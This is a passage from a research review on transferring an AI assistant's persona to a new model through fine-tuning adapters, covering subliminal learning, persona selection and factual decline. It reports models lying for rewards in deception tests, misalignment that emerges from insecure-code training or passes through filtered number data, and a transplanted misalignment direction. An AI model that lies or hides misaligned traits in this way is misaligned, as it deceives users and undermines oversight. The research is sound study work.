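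The separation matters for the retraining route because a persona prompt also instructs the model to imitate. If GPT-4o writes Tarn's replies from such a prompt, the target may learn Tarn's short, dry sentences and still tell customers that OpenAI made it. Adding a few conversations in which Tarn gives the correct name and maker should easily correct this, but it would not show that anything else had transferred.

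A prompted identity can still affect a target's name under other conditions. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) told a Qwen model that it was Qwen, Claude, GPT, Llama or Mistral, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They trained Gemma models on the numbers alone, and trained control Gemma models on numbers from a Qwen model with no assigned identity. The assigned name reached first place in the Gemma models' ranking with 20,000 examples for Qwen, 50,000 for Llama and Mistral, and 100,000 for Claude and GPT.

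This result does not directly contradict the imitation experiment, because Dong and colleagues assigned an identity instead of asking for an imitation and used at least 20 times as many training examples. They also compared scores for names on a fixed list, so the result does not show what the Gemma models would say in answer to an open question. But it does suggest that 1,000 examples may be too few to detect some effects, and that something other than recognisable prose can transfer a name.

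### Picking up a style without training

Style can also move with no change to the weights. Tian started conversations with one model and had another continue them. The second model's replies moved toward the first model's style. On average, a classifier's log-odds that the first model had written them rose by 6.5, which multiplies the odds by several hundred. The shift was almost as large six turns later.

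To find the cause, Tian had another model rewrite the earlier turns. Restating them in different words removed much of the shift, and rewriting them in a third model's style shifted the continuation toward that model. Very little of the text was copied directly. For DeepSeek, only 1.3% of its eight-word or eight-token sequences appeared in the earlier conversation, and excluding those sequences from the analysis left the shift unchanged.

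Other habits stayed distinct. Tian asked models to flip a coin or choose random digits and integers, because each model has its own favourites. A classifier using these choices detected every substitute, even those that had taken on the other model's writing style. Tian also found that long conversations change a model's random choices, but these changes did not make one model look like another.

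If Hollis tests the new model by continuing an old conversation with Tarn, the model will probably write somewhat like Tarn even without the adapter, and Hollis could easily mistake this for the adapter working. Every test should therefore start a new conversation, or at least compare the model with and without the adapter on the same old conversation.

### Keeping the old opinions under a new name

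The character claim also requires values to transfer, and the July experiment included a small test of this. The experimenters used the instruction-trained Qwen3.5-397B, which claimed to be Claude in 0.6% of replies before training, 4.0% after training on human answers and 40.3% after training on Sonnet 4's answers. They asked it 20 politically sensitive questions about China, five times each. Another model classified each reply by whether it asserted the Chinese government's position, criticised it, presented both sides or refused to answer.

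Claude and GPT-4o almost never asserted the Chinese government's position. All the trained versions of Qwen did so significantly more often, including the one that had learned from Claude. When asked about Taiwan, that version called it an inalienable part of China in all five replies, while Sonnet 4 described its status as "complex and contested". The adapter changed the name the model gave for itself in two-fifths of the answers about identity, but it did not transfer Claude's position.

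This result shows that a model can say it is Claude without having Claude's opinions. It tells us less about whether opinions can transfer, because the training text consisted of everyday requests and gave the adapter little opportunity to learn how Claude handles a disputed political question. Qwen's developers may also have trained these answers particularly firmly. A fairer test would include opinions the developers had no special reason to train, such as how much risk to recommend to someone choosing a pension.

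The test also asked about politics and identity in separate conversations. The model claimed to be Claude only 40.3% of the time, so it may not have been producing a Claude-like persona when it answered about Taiwan. Asking for its name and then about politics in the same conversation would show whether its political answers differ when it answers "Claude" rather than "Qwen".

Some evidence from an earlier model suggests that these positions depend on features of their own. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the activations of different language models to find features that one has and another lacks. In Qwen3-8B it identifies features connected with particular pro-China narratives. When the researchers strengthened these features, the model answered "What's on your mind?" with political statements instead of its normal neutral reply. Weakening them had no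 interpretable effect. The features can therefore produce the stance, but an adapter may not have to change them to remove it. Qwen3-8B is also much smaller than the model in the China test.

### What a name in the prompt can change

If an adapter makes a target model call itself Claude, the name alone might change how the model behaves. A July 2026 study tested this possibility in seven models by adding a line such as "You are Claude" to their system prompts, without training an adapter or otherwise changing the models. The researchers used Personascope and some additional tests to see what changed. The results therefore show what behaviour a name can elicit from a model, but they are not direct evidence of what an adapter can transfer.

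Most models adopted a new name easily, giving it at least 90% of the time in 29 of 38 combinations. The effects on behaviour varied much more and were largest in GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

On questions about six subjects that the Chinese government restricts, GLM gave uncensored answers 17% of the time with no system prompt and 85% when told that it was Claude. Telling it that its developer was a Western laboratory also raised the rate, to between 62% and 81%, while telling it that its developer was in Beijing raised it to only 27%. GLM seems to adjust its answers to the country it is supposedly working in, so the change may have little to do with Claude in particular.

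Qwen3-235B, by contrast, gave no uncensored answers under any identity or location, and normally recited the official position. Even an explicit instruction to be Claude had no effect, which helps explain why the adapter failed to change a related Qwen model's opinions. An adapter that gave GLM the name Claude might change its stance, even though Qwen's would not change. Nobody has tested that, so the China result for Qwen should not be generalised to all adapters.

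The study also measured deception in five invented situations where a lie would bring a reward. In one, a hiring manager asks whether the model has finished summarising a document and says that only candidates who answer yes will get the job. With no system prompt, GLM made up a summary of a document that did not exist, but when told it was Claude, it refused to lie.

Across all five situations, GLM lied 63% to 69% of the time without a system prompt and 22% of the time when given Claude's name. The real Claude's rate was near zero. GLM also lied less when given its own name, the name ChatGPT or a plain description as a helpful assistant. All the assistant identities produced rates between 20% and 40%, and Claude's name had no statistically significant advantage. A prompt containing only the date reduced the rate to 43%.

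These controls change what T means. If we start from 69% and treat Claude's rate as zero, the Claude prompt gives a T of about 0.68, but the date alone, which contains no information about Claude, gives about 0.38. GLM apparently behaves unusually when it has no system prompt, and almost any sign of an ordinary assistant setting brings its behaviour closer to that of Claude and GPT-5.2, both of which rarely lied. On these safety measures, GLM under Claude's name was no closer to Claude than to GPT-5.2.

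Writing style distinguishes those two models better. The researchers counted some phrases and punctuation marks in the replies to the deception tests. The figures are percentages of replies, and T compares GLM under Claude's name with the real Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | GLM, no prompt | GLM as Claude | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening such as "I want to be direct with you" | 88 | 0 | 12 | 42 | 0.39 |
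| "genuinely" | 92 | 37 | 28 | 69 | 0.64 |
| "I appreciate" | 1 | 0 | 11 | 61 | −5.0 |
| Em dash | 0 | 92 | 54 | 93 | −0.72 |

GLM's style moved closer to Claude's on two of the features and further from it on the other two. It used "I appreciate" in 61% of replies, although Claude almost never did in these tests, and GLM's use of dashes came to match GPT-5.2's. The researchers suggest that GLM had learned a stereotype of how Claude talks. That is plausible, but they chose the features by hand. The published comparison also omits GLM's style under a plain assistant prompt, so some of these changes might have occurred under any assistant's name.

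An adapter could exaggerate a persona in the same way. If it makes the target imitate a well-known character instead of the source, the result may depend on the target's training data about that character.

Telling a model that it is a different model can change some of its behaviour but leave other dispositions intact, even conspicuous ones. After repeated rejections of its work, Gemma gave increasingly distressed replies and ended the conversation. It did this in all nine trials even when told that it was Claude. None of the other models did this when told that they were Gemma.

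Name changes did not always make models more honest, either. Under Claude's name, Llama's rate of deception rose from 74% to 87% and Gemma's from 87% to 97%. The researchers suspected that an explicit identity encouraged these models to treat the situation as a role-play. The scores probably do not depend much on the judge, because a second judge from a different company agreed with 94% to 99% of the deception verdicts. But the situations were fictional and openly offered a reward for lying, so the scores measure willingness to lie in a short exercise.

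For Hollis, the study is a reason to test the unadapted target with a plain assistant prompt as well as with a description of Tarn. If the plain prompt has the same effect as the adapter, the adapter may only have activated a behaviour the target could already produce.

### Kimi's uncertain history

Kimi K3 responded to the name very differently from GLM. On 17 July, with no system prompt, it called itself Kimi in six of ten replies and Claude in the other four. When told that it was Claude, it agreed only half the time. Three days later the researchers repeated the direct question, and the model answered "Kimi" every time. It also never claimed to be Claude in 40 further replies to other prompts. Moonshot had probably changed how it served the model, so a result for a hosted model may be out of date within days.

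The name in the prompt made little difference to Kimi's behaviour. Kimi lied in at most 1% of the deception trials under any of the prompts, as a careful assistant from any company might. Using Claude's name did not make its style more like Claude's. It opened with phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 11% of replies, both with no prompt and as Claude, compared with 88% for Claude itself.

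The censorship test provided little evidence about Kimi's weights because Moonshot's service blocked 40 of the 48 questions before they reached the model. The remaining eight were about Xinjiang, and Kimi gave the official position on all of them, whatever name it had.

Some of Kimi's claims to be Claude may come from how the service handled requests rather than from training on Claude's output. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports a similar accusation by Anthropic against DeepSeek. These are a competitor's allegations, but if some test questions did reach Claude, a few replies that said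 "Claude" would have been correct.

Forwarding probably does not explain most of the results, because Kimi's replies used Claude's characteristic phrases much less often than Claude did. Running Kimi's published weights on the researchers' own machines would settle that question and remove the filter, but it would not reveal how much of Claude's output Moonshot had used in training. To measure what a new adapter contributes, an experimenter would do better to start with a model such as OLMo, because anyone can search its original training text for the source's name and writing.

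## Two explanations of why a disposition crosses

OLMo-3 learned to call itself Claude from answers that never mentioned Claude, while a Qwen model that learned the same name kept its own position on Taiwan. There are two main explanations of why some traits cross and others do not. One is that the source and target share their starting weights, so training the target on the source's text moves its weights in the direction the source's had already moved. The other is that the target learned to produce many characters in pretraining, and the update makes one of them likely. Hollis has reason to choose a close relative of the old model if the first explanation is right, and any model that has learned about characters like Tarn if the second is.

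### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a love of owls, by prompting or fine-tuning it. This model, the teacher, then wrote number sequences, computer code or worked solutions to maths problems, all unrelated to the trait. The researchers discarded any text that referred to the trait and used the rest to fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the model they had started with. The student tended to pick up the teacher's trait.

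*Nature* published the work in April 2026. According to a Nature Asia press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named a GPT-4.1 teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers also became misaligned and gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had already removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

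Cloud and colleagues could not reliably detect the traits in the text by reading many examples themselves, asking language models to classify them, or putting them in a model's prompt. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. Among different models, only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved stage of an earlier model. If so, GPT-4.1 may have been an unusually good target for GPT-4o's habits, though this comparison covered only favourite animals.

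### The first-order result

Cloud and colleagues proved that one small enough training step on a teacher's output moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the text is about.

Let θ₀ be the weights from which both models start, and let f(x; θ) be the list of numbers that a model with weights θ outputs for a text x. The teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount d. To first order, its output for x changes by:

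f(x; θ₀ + d) − f(x; θ₀) ≈ Jd

J is the matrix of derivatives at θ₀, which gives the effect of each weight on each output. The student starts at θ₀ and trains to reduce half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. That difference is initially Jd, so one step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by:

s = η JᵀJd

The inner product of the two changes is therefore:

d·s = η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

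A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. This holds for any text x, including a list of numbers. The inner product is zero only if the teacher's training had no first-order effect on its output for that text.

This result is about weights, and a particular behaviour could still move away from the teacher's. Suppose a model has two weights that affect its number sequences equally (J = [1, 1]), and the teacher changed only the first, so d = (1, 0). Then s = η(1, 1), which means the student has moved toward the teacher on the first weight but has also changed the second. If raising the second weight reduces rechecking twice as much as raising the first increases it, the student will recheck less.

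The guarantee is stronger when the teacher's change is a small gradient step on some loss M, such as the loss on examples of rechecking. Then d = −ε∇M, where ε is the teacher's learning rate. To first order, the student's step changes M by −(d·s)/ε, which is never positive, so imitating the teacher's numbers cannot make the student worse at the rechecking examples.

The derivation fails if the student starts from different weights. Let h(x; φ₀) be the student's initial output and K its matrix of derivatives. The inner product becomes:

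d·s = η(Kd)·(f(x; θ₀) − h(x; φ₀) + Jd)

The difference f − h covers everything on which the two models already disagreed, and it can easily be much larger than Jd. An experimenter could remove it by comparing the student with one trained on the unmodified teacher's text, but the remaining term, η(Kd)·(Jd), need not be positive. Kd is the effect the teacher's weight change would have inside the student, where the same weight may have a different function. Adapter conversion has the same coordinate problem. If the models have different numbers of weights, Kd is undefined. A trait may still cross between unrelated models, but the algebra does not guarantee it.

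Real experiments depart from the derivation even when the models match. Training takes many steps rather than one. A teacher prompted to love owls has unchanged weights, so there is no d unless the prompt affects the output much as a small weight change would. A low-rank adapter also restricts the student. Its first step can change the weights only through the random matrix A, which multiplies the step by AᵀA. The inner product is still non-negative on average over random choices of A, but it can be negative for a particular A.

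### Rank and context

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* tested how the effect depends on these practical choices, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained each student on 10,000 number sequences and then asked for its favourite animal in 50 ways. As adapter rank increased, the effect rose and then fell, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank.

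The results for a teacher that loved wolves also show how much the prompt matters. Every student in this table was trained with Qwen's default system prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned wolves, which was 8.9% without an adapter.

| Adapter rank | Tested with the same prompt | Tested with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 12.9 |
| 32 | 50.4 | 12.9 |
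| 128 | 37.1 | 10.8 |
| 256 | 22.0 | 10.7 |

When the researchers changed the name in the prompt to ChatGPT for both training and testing, the rank-8 student mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time. The same student mentioned wolves only 0.9% of the time under the Qwen prompt. The preference depended on particular words in the prompt. For students trained with the default prompt, switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect, and switching it on everywhere else recovered very little.

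The first-order result may help explain the weak transfer at low ranks, where the random matrix A lets the weights move in only a few directions. But it doesn't explain the fall at high ranks, because full fine-tuning doesn't restrict the student's step. The researchers suggest that at some ranks the student matches the teacher's numbers by acquiring the preference that produced them, while other students match the numbers without it. On this view, shared weights make it possible for the student to acquire the trait, but the rest of training determines whether the student keeps it.

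The paper's title calls the effect an "artifact", but this is harder to establish for the OpenAI models, where the effect is strongest, because OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes them. Among open models, the researchers found the effect in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. If Hollis hopes that Tarn's text will transfer more than it openly shows, it makes sense to try several ranks and to test the new model under the exact prompt that customers' conversations will use.

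### Sentiment that crosses between families

A later experiment transferred preferences between model families using ordinary answers instead of numbers. The experimenters told Gemma 3 12B to answer open-ended requests briefly while expressing a love of Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. For each subject, they used about a hundred search patterns to remove direct and indirect references. GPT-5-mini then rated each of the 10,000 remaining answers three times for hidden approval, and the experimenters discarded any answer with a rating above zero.

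They trained Qwen3 14B, OLMo2 13B, Gemma 3 4B and the original Gemma 3 12B on the resulting text. Before training, the models almost never named the chosen subject as their favourite leader, place or religion. After 300 steps, they did so some of the time. Gemma 3 12B had written the text but was no more susceptible than Qwen3 14B, so shared weights did not visibly strengthen the transfer.

The answers looked normal but still carried associations with the subject. Asked for a colour that describes joy, Gemma answered "Gold" in the Catholic version and "Cornflower blue" in the British one. Its metaphor for winter in the British version was "A grey, tweed cloak." No single answer reveals the subject, but thousands could make one subject more likely than others. Models from different families learn many of the same associations from similar text.

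The mistakes support this interpretation. After the stricter filtering, OLMo often preferred Eastern Orthodoxy to Catholicism. Some models trained to love Stalin chose Lenin, and some trained to love the United Kingdom chose Ireland. These wrong answers are close in meaning to the intended ones, and a disturbance that depended on coordinates specific to one model would not be expected to favour them. The transfer appears to work through a different mechanism from subliminal learning through numbers, rather than being an exception to the rule about shared weights.

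A possible exception is Dong and colleagues' experiment, in which an assigned name passed from Qwen to Gemma through numbers alone. The two models had no shared weights and no obvious associations that could explain the transfer. Nature Asia's press release says that subliminal learning "mainly occurs" between copies of the same model, which is more cautious than the original announcement and fits the evidence better.

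The sentiment result is more relevant to Tarn than the owl result is, because Tarn's conversations have meaningful content. Hollis has no reason to hide the rechecking, and a new model from another family can learn it from the replies. Shared weights would matter only for habits that don't show in the text.

### The persona selection model

The second explanation starts with pretraining. A model can better predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument if it represents who is speaking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining therefore teaches a language model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. They consider this account useful but are unsure how complete it is, and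 they credit earlier writers with the general idea.

The account treats every training example as evidence about the character. If the model trains on reply y to message x, the question is what sort of character would write y. In the notation of probability:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

Suppose a model initially assigns odds of 1 to 1,000 that a careful tradesman, rather than an ordinary assistant, wrote Tarn's replies, but each reply with a rechecked sum is three times as likely to come from the tradesman. Ten such replies multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, making the tradesman about 59 times as likely as the assistant. Fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation, and ten replies by one writer are not independent evidence. But the example illustrates how a small amount of text could cause a large change, including in habits that the text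 never shows.

Training on insecure code is the usual example. Someone who slips security flaws into other people's programs is more likely to be malicious in general, so a model trained on such code may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. These answers largely disappear if the user's message in each training example asks for insecure code, because writing the same code then shows only that the character is willing to follow instructions.

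Marks and colleagues also describe evidence from inside the models, a direction in activation space that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the pretrained-only versions of the models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. They acknowledge that not every representation in a finished model comes from pretraining, and that researchers may find those reused from pretraining easier to interpret, which would make the account look better supported than it is.

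If the target never encountered Tarn in training, P(Tarn) is zero, and the formula keeps it at zero however many replies Hollis adds. The target would instead take on the most similar character it had encountered, perhaps the careful tradesman, along with that character's other habits. It might recheck sums readily but also tell anecdotes about old jobs, which Tarn never does. Tarn's unusual combinations of habits would transfer last, if at all. A target that chooses Lenin instead of Stalin makes the same sort of error, as did GLM when it was told that it was Claude and overused "I appreciate". The account also fits the finding that Claude's name transferred mainly to models with recent pretraining text.

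However, Marks and colleagues say that later training both selects and refines characters, so enough of Tarn's conversations could build a character that was not there before. This makes the account hard to refute, because a quick transfer would count as selection and a slow one as refinement. It is more useful to predict that a familiar character should need fewer examples than an invented one, and that failures should resemble characters the target has already learned.

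This account also supports a recommendation from Marks and colleagues to add examples of traits that are rare in fiction, such as comfort with being switched off, to the pretraining text. Hollis cannot repeat a model's pretraining, but a smaller intervention may help. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When later told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Hollis could similarly train the new model on written descriptions of Tarn before using the old conversations.

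### A misalignment direction moved between Qwen models

If the target already contains a character, it should be possible to bring it out without training the target on examples of that character. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tried this with Qwen2.5-32B in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*. They trained rank-32 adapters on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then computed a direction for the misaligned persona as for a persona vector, by comparing activations during harmful and acceptable answers.

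Next they added that direction to the activations at a late layer of a different model. In one test, the direction came from the instruction-trained version and went into the pretrained-only version. In the other, it came from the pretrained-only version and went into a model trained on secure code. Another language model judged 2,000 answers for each condition, and the figures are the percentage that were both coherent and misaligned:

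| Model receiving the direction | Nothing added | Random direction | Misalignment direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained-only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 3.55 |
| Trained on secure code | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.35 |

Three further training runs gave an average of 2.83%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same size. Drake and Eberstadt left out a fourth run because it produced only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, too few to define a direction. The result does not look like general damage to the model, because the misaligned answers were spread over all eight test questions and a direction for sentiment had no such effect. But the effect is small, and the researchers chose the direction's strength by trying several values on the receiving models. Setting it too high made the answers incoherent.

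Drake and Eberstadt describe the models as sharing "only pretraining", but this matters for choosing between the explanations. Both models inherited the same pretrained weights, so the direction kept roughly the same meaning when it moved. The experiment supports the idea that the persona existed before instruction training, as does a separate test in which the direction was readable in the pretrained-only model. The experiment does not show that the persona would survive a move to Llama, whose coordinates differ.

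The paper is also inconsistent about which models can express the persona. It says that steering the pretrained-only model mainly makes its answers incoherent, yet that model gave 71 coherent misaligned answers in the transplant. In a later test, the same model responded to the direction while two instruction-trained models resisted it. A target may contain a persona that its later training keeps from appearing.

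Whether training on insecure code brought out the persona depended strongly on the method. The instruction-trained model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time with a rank-1 adapter, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Across several runs, rank-32 adapters averaged 3.4% and full fine-tuning 0.3%, and full fine-tuning moved the activations slightly away from the persona. Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the coding habit separately, so it uses a character that already writes such code, whereas a larger update can learn the habit without the character.

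Subliminal learning, by contrast, was weak at the lowest ranks, but in both cases the unexpected trait disappeared under full fine-tuning. The pattern with insecure code is not general. Smaller Qwen models showed no peak at low rank, and other researchers have reported that full fine-tuning on insecure code does misalign GPT-4o. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the instruction-trained model on openly bad medical advice instead of code, 22% of its answers were misaligned.

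This suggests that a very small adapter might make the new model a generally careful character who is not quite Tarn, while a large one might learn to recheck only the kinds of sum in the training text. Nobody has tested this for a harmless disposition, so Hollis would need to compare adapters of different ranks on sums that the training text did not cover.

### Persona effects in different models

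Selection would be most useful for moving Tarn if different models had learned similar characters. The persona prompts that Zhou and colleagues tested provide some evidence on this. The researchers changed one attribute in a prompt, such as a person's tolerance for risk, and measured how much the log-odds of one answer over another shifted. They did this in each model before and after instruction training, then fitted a multiplier, or gain, for each attribute and type of task:

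effect after training ≈ gain × effect before training

Gains borrowed from another model, with a single adjustable strength, did worse than one common multiplier in 40 of 42 transfers, and significantly worse in 29. The difference was clearest in OLMo-3, where the model's own gains reduced the prediction error by 3.1% of the total squared effect, while borrowed gains increased it by 1.8% on average.

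Two of the models, Tülu and Llama-3.1, started from the same pretrained weights, but borrowing gains between them gave no significant benefit in either direction. Each model's gains did predict the other better than randomly shuffled gains, which suggests that training had changed their personas in partly similar ways, but not similar enough for one model's gains to be useful for the other.

This failure is narrower than it first appears, because the gains describe only how instruction training changed persona effects. Zhou and colleagues also predicted one trained model's persona effects directly from another's. The median score was 0.47, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than assuming that personas have no effect. Predictions made by rescaling the target model's own effects from before instruction training scored between 0.62 and 0.79. Models from different families therefore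 seem to agree fairly well about how a given sort of person would answer, which fits the selection account, but a model's own pretraining predicts its persona effects better. If Hollis trained two different models on the same conversations, the two Tarns would probably be similar but distinguishable.

### Where the explanations predict different results

The two explanations can both be true, since one mainly concerns signals that a reader cannot see and the other concerns evidence about a character. They still predict different results when an experimenter changes one part of a transfer:

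| Change to the experiment | If shared weights are responsible | If selection is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated model paraphrases the training text | Most of the effect disappears | Most of the effect survives |
| The target learned from the same text but began with different random weights | Transfer becomes weak or unpredictable | Transfer stays about as strong |
| The character is invented instead of familiar | Little difference | Transfer is slower and drifts toward a familiar character |
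| The target first reads descriptions of the character | Little difference | Transfer becomes easier |

The caveman experiment was close to the first test, but it cannot distinguish between the explanations because the rewriting removed Claude's visible style along with its exact wording. A fairer test would change the wording but preserve the habit. For Tarn, the paraphrase would keep every recheck and short sentence.

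One small experiment has tried something like the second test, using five versions of a Pythia model with 410 million weights. The versions began with different random weights and saw their pretraining text in different batches. The experimenter steered each version toward entertainment as a subject and used it to choose between ready-made answers to 10,000 questions. Each version then trained on the choices of every version. Two of the five could both teach and learn the trait fairly well, and the others mostly could not. This result fits neither explanation. If shared weights were responsible, each student should have learned best from its own version's choices, and if selection were responsible, most students should have learned from most teachers. The result suggests that some models are more receptive to a given trait for reasons that neither explanation covers, though one trait in very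 small models is weak evidence.

Nobody seems to have run the third test on a whole persona. Hollis could do it by training four adapters of the same rank, two on Tarn and two on a well-known fictional character who also checks everything, with the same number of conversations for each. One adapter of each pair would go on a close relative of the source model and the other on an unrelated model. If shared weights explain the transfer, the close relative should do better with both characters, whereas if selection explains it, the well-known character should do better on both models. It would help to measure rechecking after 50, 200 and 1,000 conversations, because with enough training all four might recheck equally often. It would also help to record habits that appear without being in the training text. If the new models start producing anecdotes about old jobs, for example, the adapters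 have probably selected a tradesman character that those models had already learned.

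## What happens to the model's facts

If the new Tarn's replies to customers include anecdotes about old jobs, those anecdotes describe events that never happened. Factual confusion means false statements that an update causes, and Hollis could find three kinds.

The new model may make false claims about itself, such as who made it, what it can do or when its training text ends. Suppose the old Tarn could look up stock and its conversations contain lines like "I've checked, and there are 300 in the yard." The new model may learn to write such lines even though it has no connection to the stock system. The claim was true of the old model, so correcting errors in the old conversations would not remove it.

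The new model may also invent memories of the persona's past. For example, a returning customer might ask whether Tarn remembers her extension and get the reply that it quoted her for slates in March, when she has only bought sand. The old conversations often show Tarn recalling an order, so a model can learn to claim to remember orders without learning what customers bought.

Finally, the update may remove or alter the target's knowledge of the world. For example, its answer for the number of bricks in a square metre of single-skin wall may change from about sixty to forty-five. These errors are the easiest to miss because they can be about any subject, including ones that Tarn never discussed. Most experiments on adapters and facts measure this kind of error.

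### Disposition Distillation

The most direct warning for Hollis comes from *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026). Sadasivan tried to train small models to have habits much like Tarn's, including checking their work, admitting uncertainty and making use of corrections.

Three teacher models wrote the training text in four stages. Kimi K2.5 supplied warmth, GLM-5 supplied rigour, MiniMax M2.7 criticised the result, and GLM-5 then wrote a final version with honest statements of uncertainty. Sadasivan used 1,085 of these examples to train a low-rank adapter for Qwen3-0.6B, and later trained adapters for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 4 E2B. Two more models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and SmolLM2-1.7B, were used only in experiments that did not change the weights. Gemma is the largest of the five, with about 2.3 billion effective parameters.

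Two early gains in Qwen3-0.6B's scores were not real. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, its score appeared to rise from 14.6% to 29.9%. On 500 questions testing whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, judged by Claude Opus 4.6, its score appeared to rise by 33.9 points. Sadasivan discovered the problem by retesting the model after drafting a paper around these results but before releasing it.

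The first HumanEval test had cut off every answer at 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024, the untrained model scored 36.0% and the trained one 28.0%, a loss of eight points. The longer limit raised the untrained model's score by 21 points and did not help the trained one at all, so the short limit must mainly have lowered the untrained model's score. Sadasivan blames the trained model's long reasoning, which left too little room for code, but that would have lowered the trained model's score in the first test, where it scored higher than the untrained model.

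The self-awareness gain came from unequal judging. The judge had different prompts for the two models and counted the trained model's hedging phrases as self-awareness, whether or not it hedged in the right places. With identical prompts and settings, the trained model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the untrained one 12.39.

Sadasivan also told the models that their first answer was wrong and checked whether they could fix it. The trained model, which had learned to write "let me reconsider", succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the untrained one. The new Tarn could likewise write that it is rechecking a sum and then repeat the wrong total, so Hollis should plant errors in some sums and count how many the model catches.

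Qwen3-1.7B lost more, with its score on a second coding test falling from 83.5% to 67.7% with an adapter on only the attention matrices, and to 62.8% with one on all the matrices. Sadasivan found that 89% of the teachers' answers were essays, and the trained model wrote essays about code when asked for code. This failure probably has more to do with unsuitable training text than with dispositions.

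Sadasivan checked whether the problem was specific to Qwen or to coding by training a rank-64 attention adapter for Gemma on French cooking, followed by a round of preference training. For each of 100 new questions, DeepSeek V3.2 listed three to five facts that a good answer should contain. The share of these facts that Gemma included fell from 0.452 to 0.379, or about 0.3 fewer facts per answer if the average list had four. The training answers were correct. The one on beurre blanc, for example, gave the critical temperature of 88°C.

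Sadasivan's explanation is that the teachers' style was uniform while their content varied. Every answer had the same warm opening, headings and teaching tone, but the facts were different each time. One can write the change that example i pushes for as gᵢ = s + cᵢ, where s is the shared style and cᵢ is that example's content. The average over n examples is:

average push = s + (c₁ + … + cₙ)/n

If the content pushes are each as large as s but point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel. Their average over n examples is about 1/√n the size of s, which is about 3% of s for 1,085 examples.

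This would explain why a model learns a style faster than new facts, but not why it loses facts it already had. Sadasivan proposes that those facts stay in the feed-forward layers, but the attention layers, now adjusted for style, no longer reach them. Sadasivan acknowledges that the experiment does not test this. One could test the first part by training on the same facts in many different styles. Asking Gemma directly for the missing facts would also help. The score counts what an answer leaves out, so if Gemma still gives 88°C when asked for the temperature, it has become less thorough but has not forgotten that fact.

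The experiments without training failed too. Sadasivan weakened the attention heads that seemed most connected with a disposition, but none of five attempts shifted the disposition cleanly. One looked promising but failed with a different random seed. Sadasivan also trained a simple classifier to predict from Gemma's final activations whether an answer was correct. It scored 0.683 on the original questions, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.516 on new ones. Before any of these interventions, Gemma sounded confident in 91.4% of its correct cooking answers and 90.5% of its wrong ones. An adapter could teach such a model to hedge more often, but would struggle to teach it to hedge more on wrong answers than on correct ones.

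These results don't show that larger models would fail in the same way. Maiya and colleagues trained lasting personas into models with 4 to 8 billion weights, although Qwen's accuracy on questions about common misconceptions also fell in their work. There was also no comparison with an adapter trained on plain answers in a neutral style, so it is unclear whether the dispositions contributed to the loss.

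### Warmth, or any retraining

Many users wanted to keep GPT-4o's warmth, but making a model warmer may also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models of different sizes to be warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they gave more bad medical advice and supported conspiracy theories more often. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, particularly when the user sounded sad.

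Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that empathy causes these declines. Fine-tuning in a neutral tone also made models less reliable, and they attribute this to the mismatch between training on emotional conversations and testing on factual questions. When they trained on examples suited to the task and let the tone vary with the situation, both empathy and reliability improved.

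If they are right, Hollis doesn't need to make Tarn less warm. It would be more useful to include plenty of technical questions in the training text and to train a control adapter on neutral answers to the same questions. But Sadasivan's cooking text matched its test and Gemma still did worse, so matching the subject matter may not be enough for a very small model.

### Unfamiliar facts in the training text

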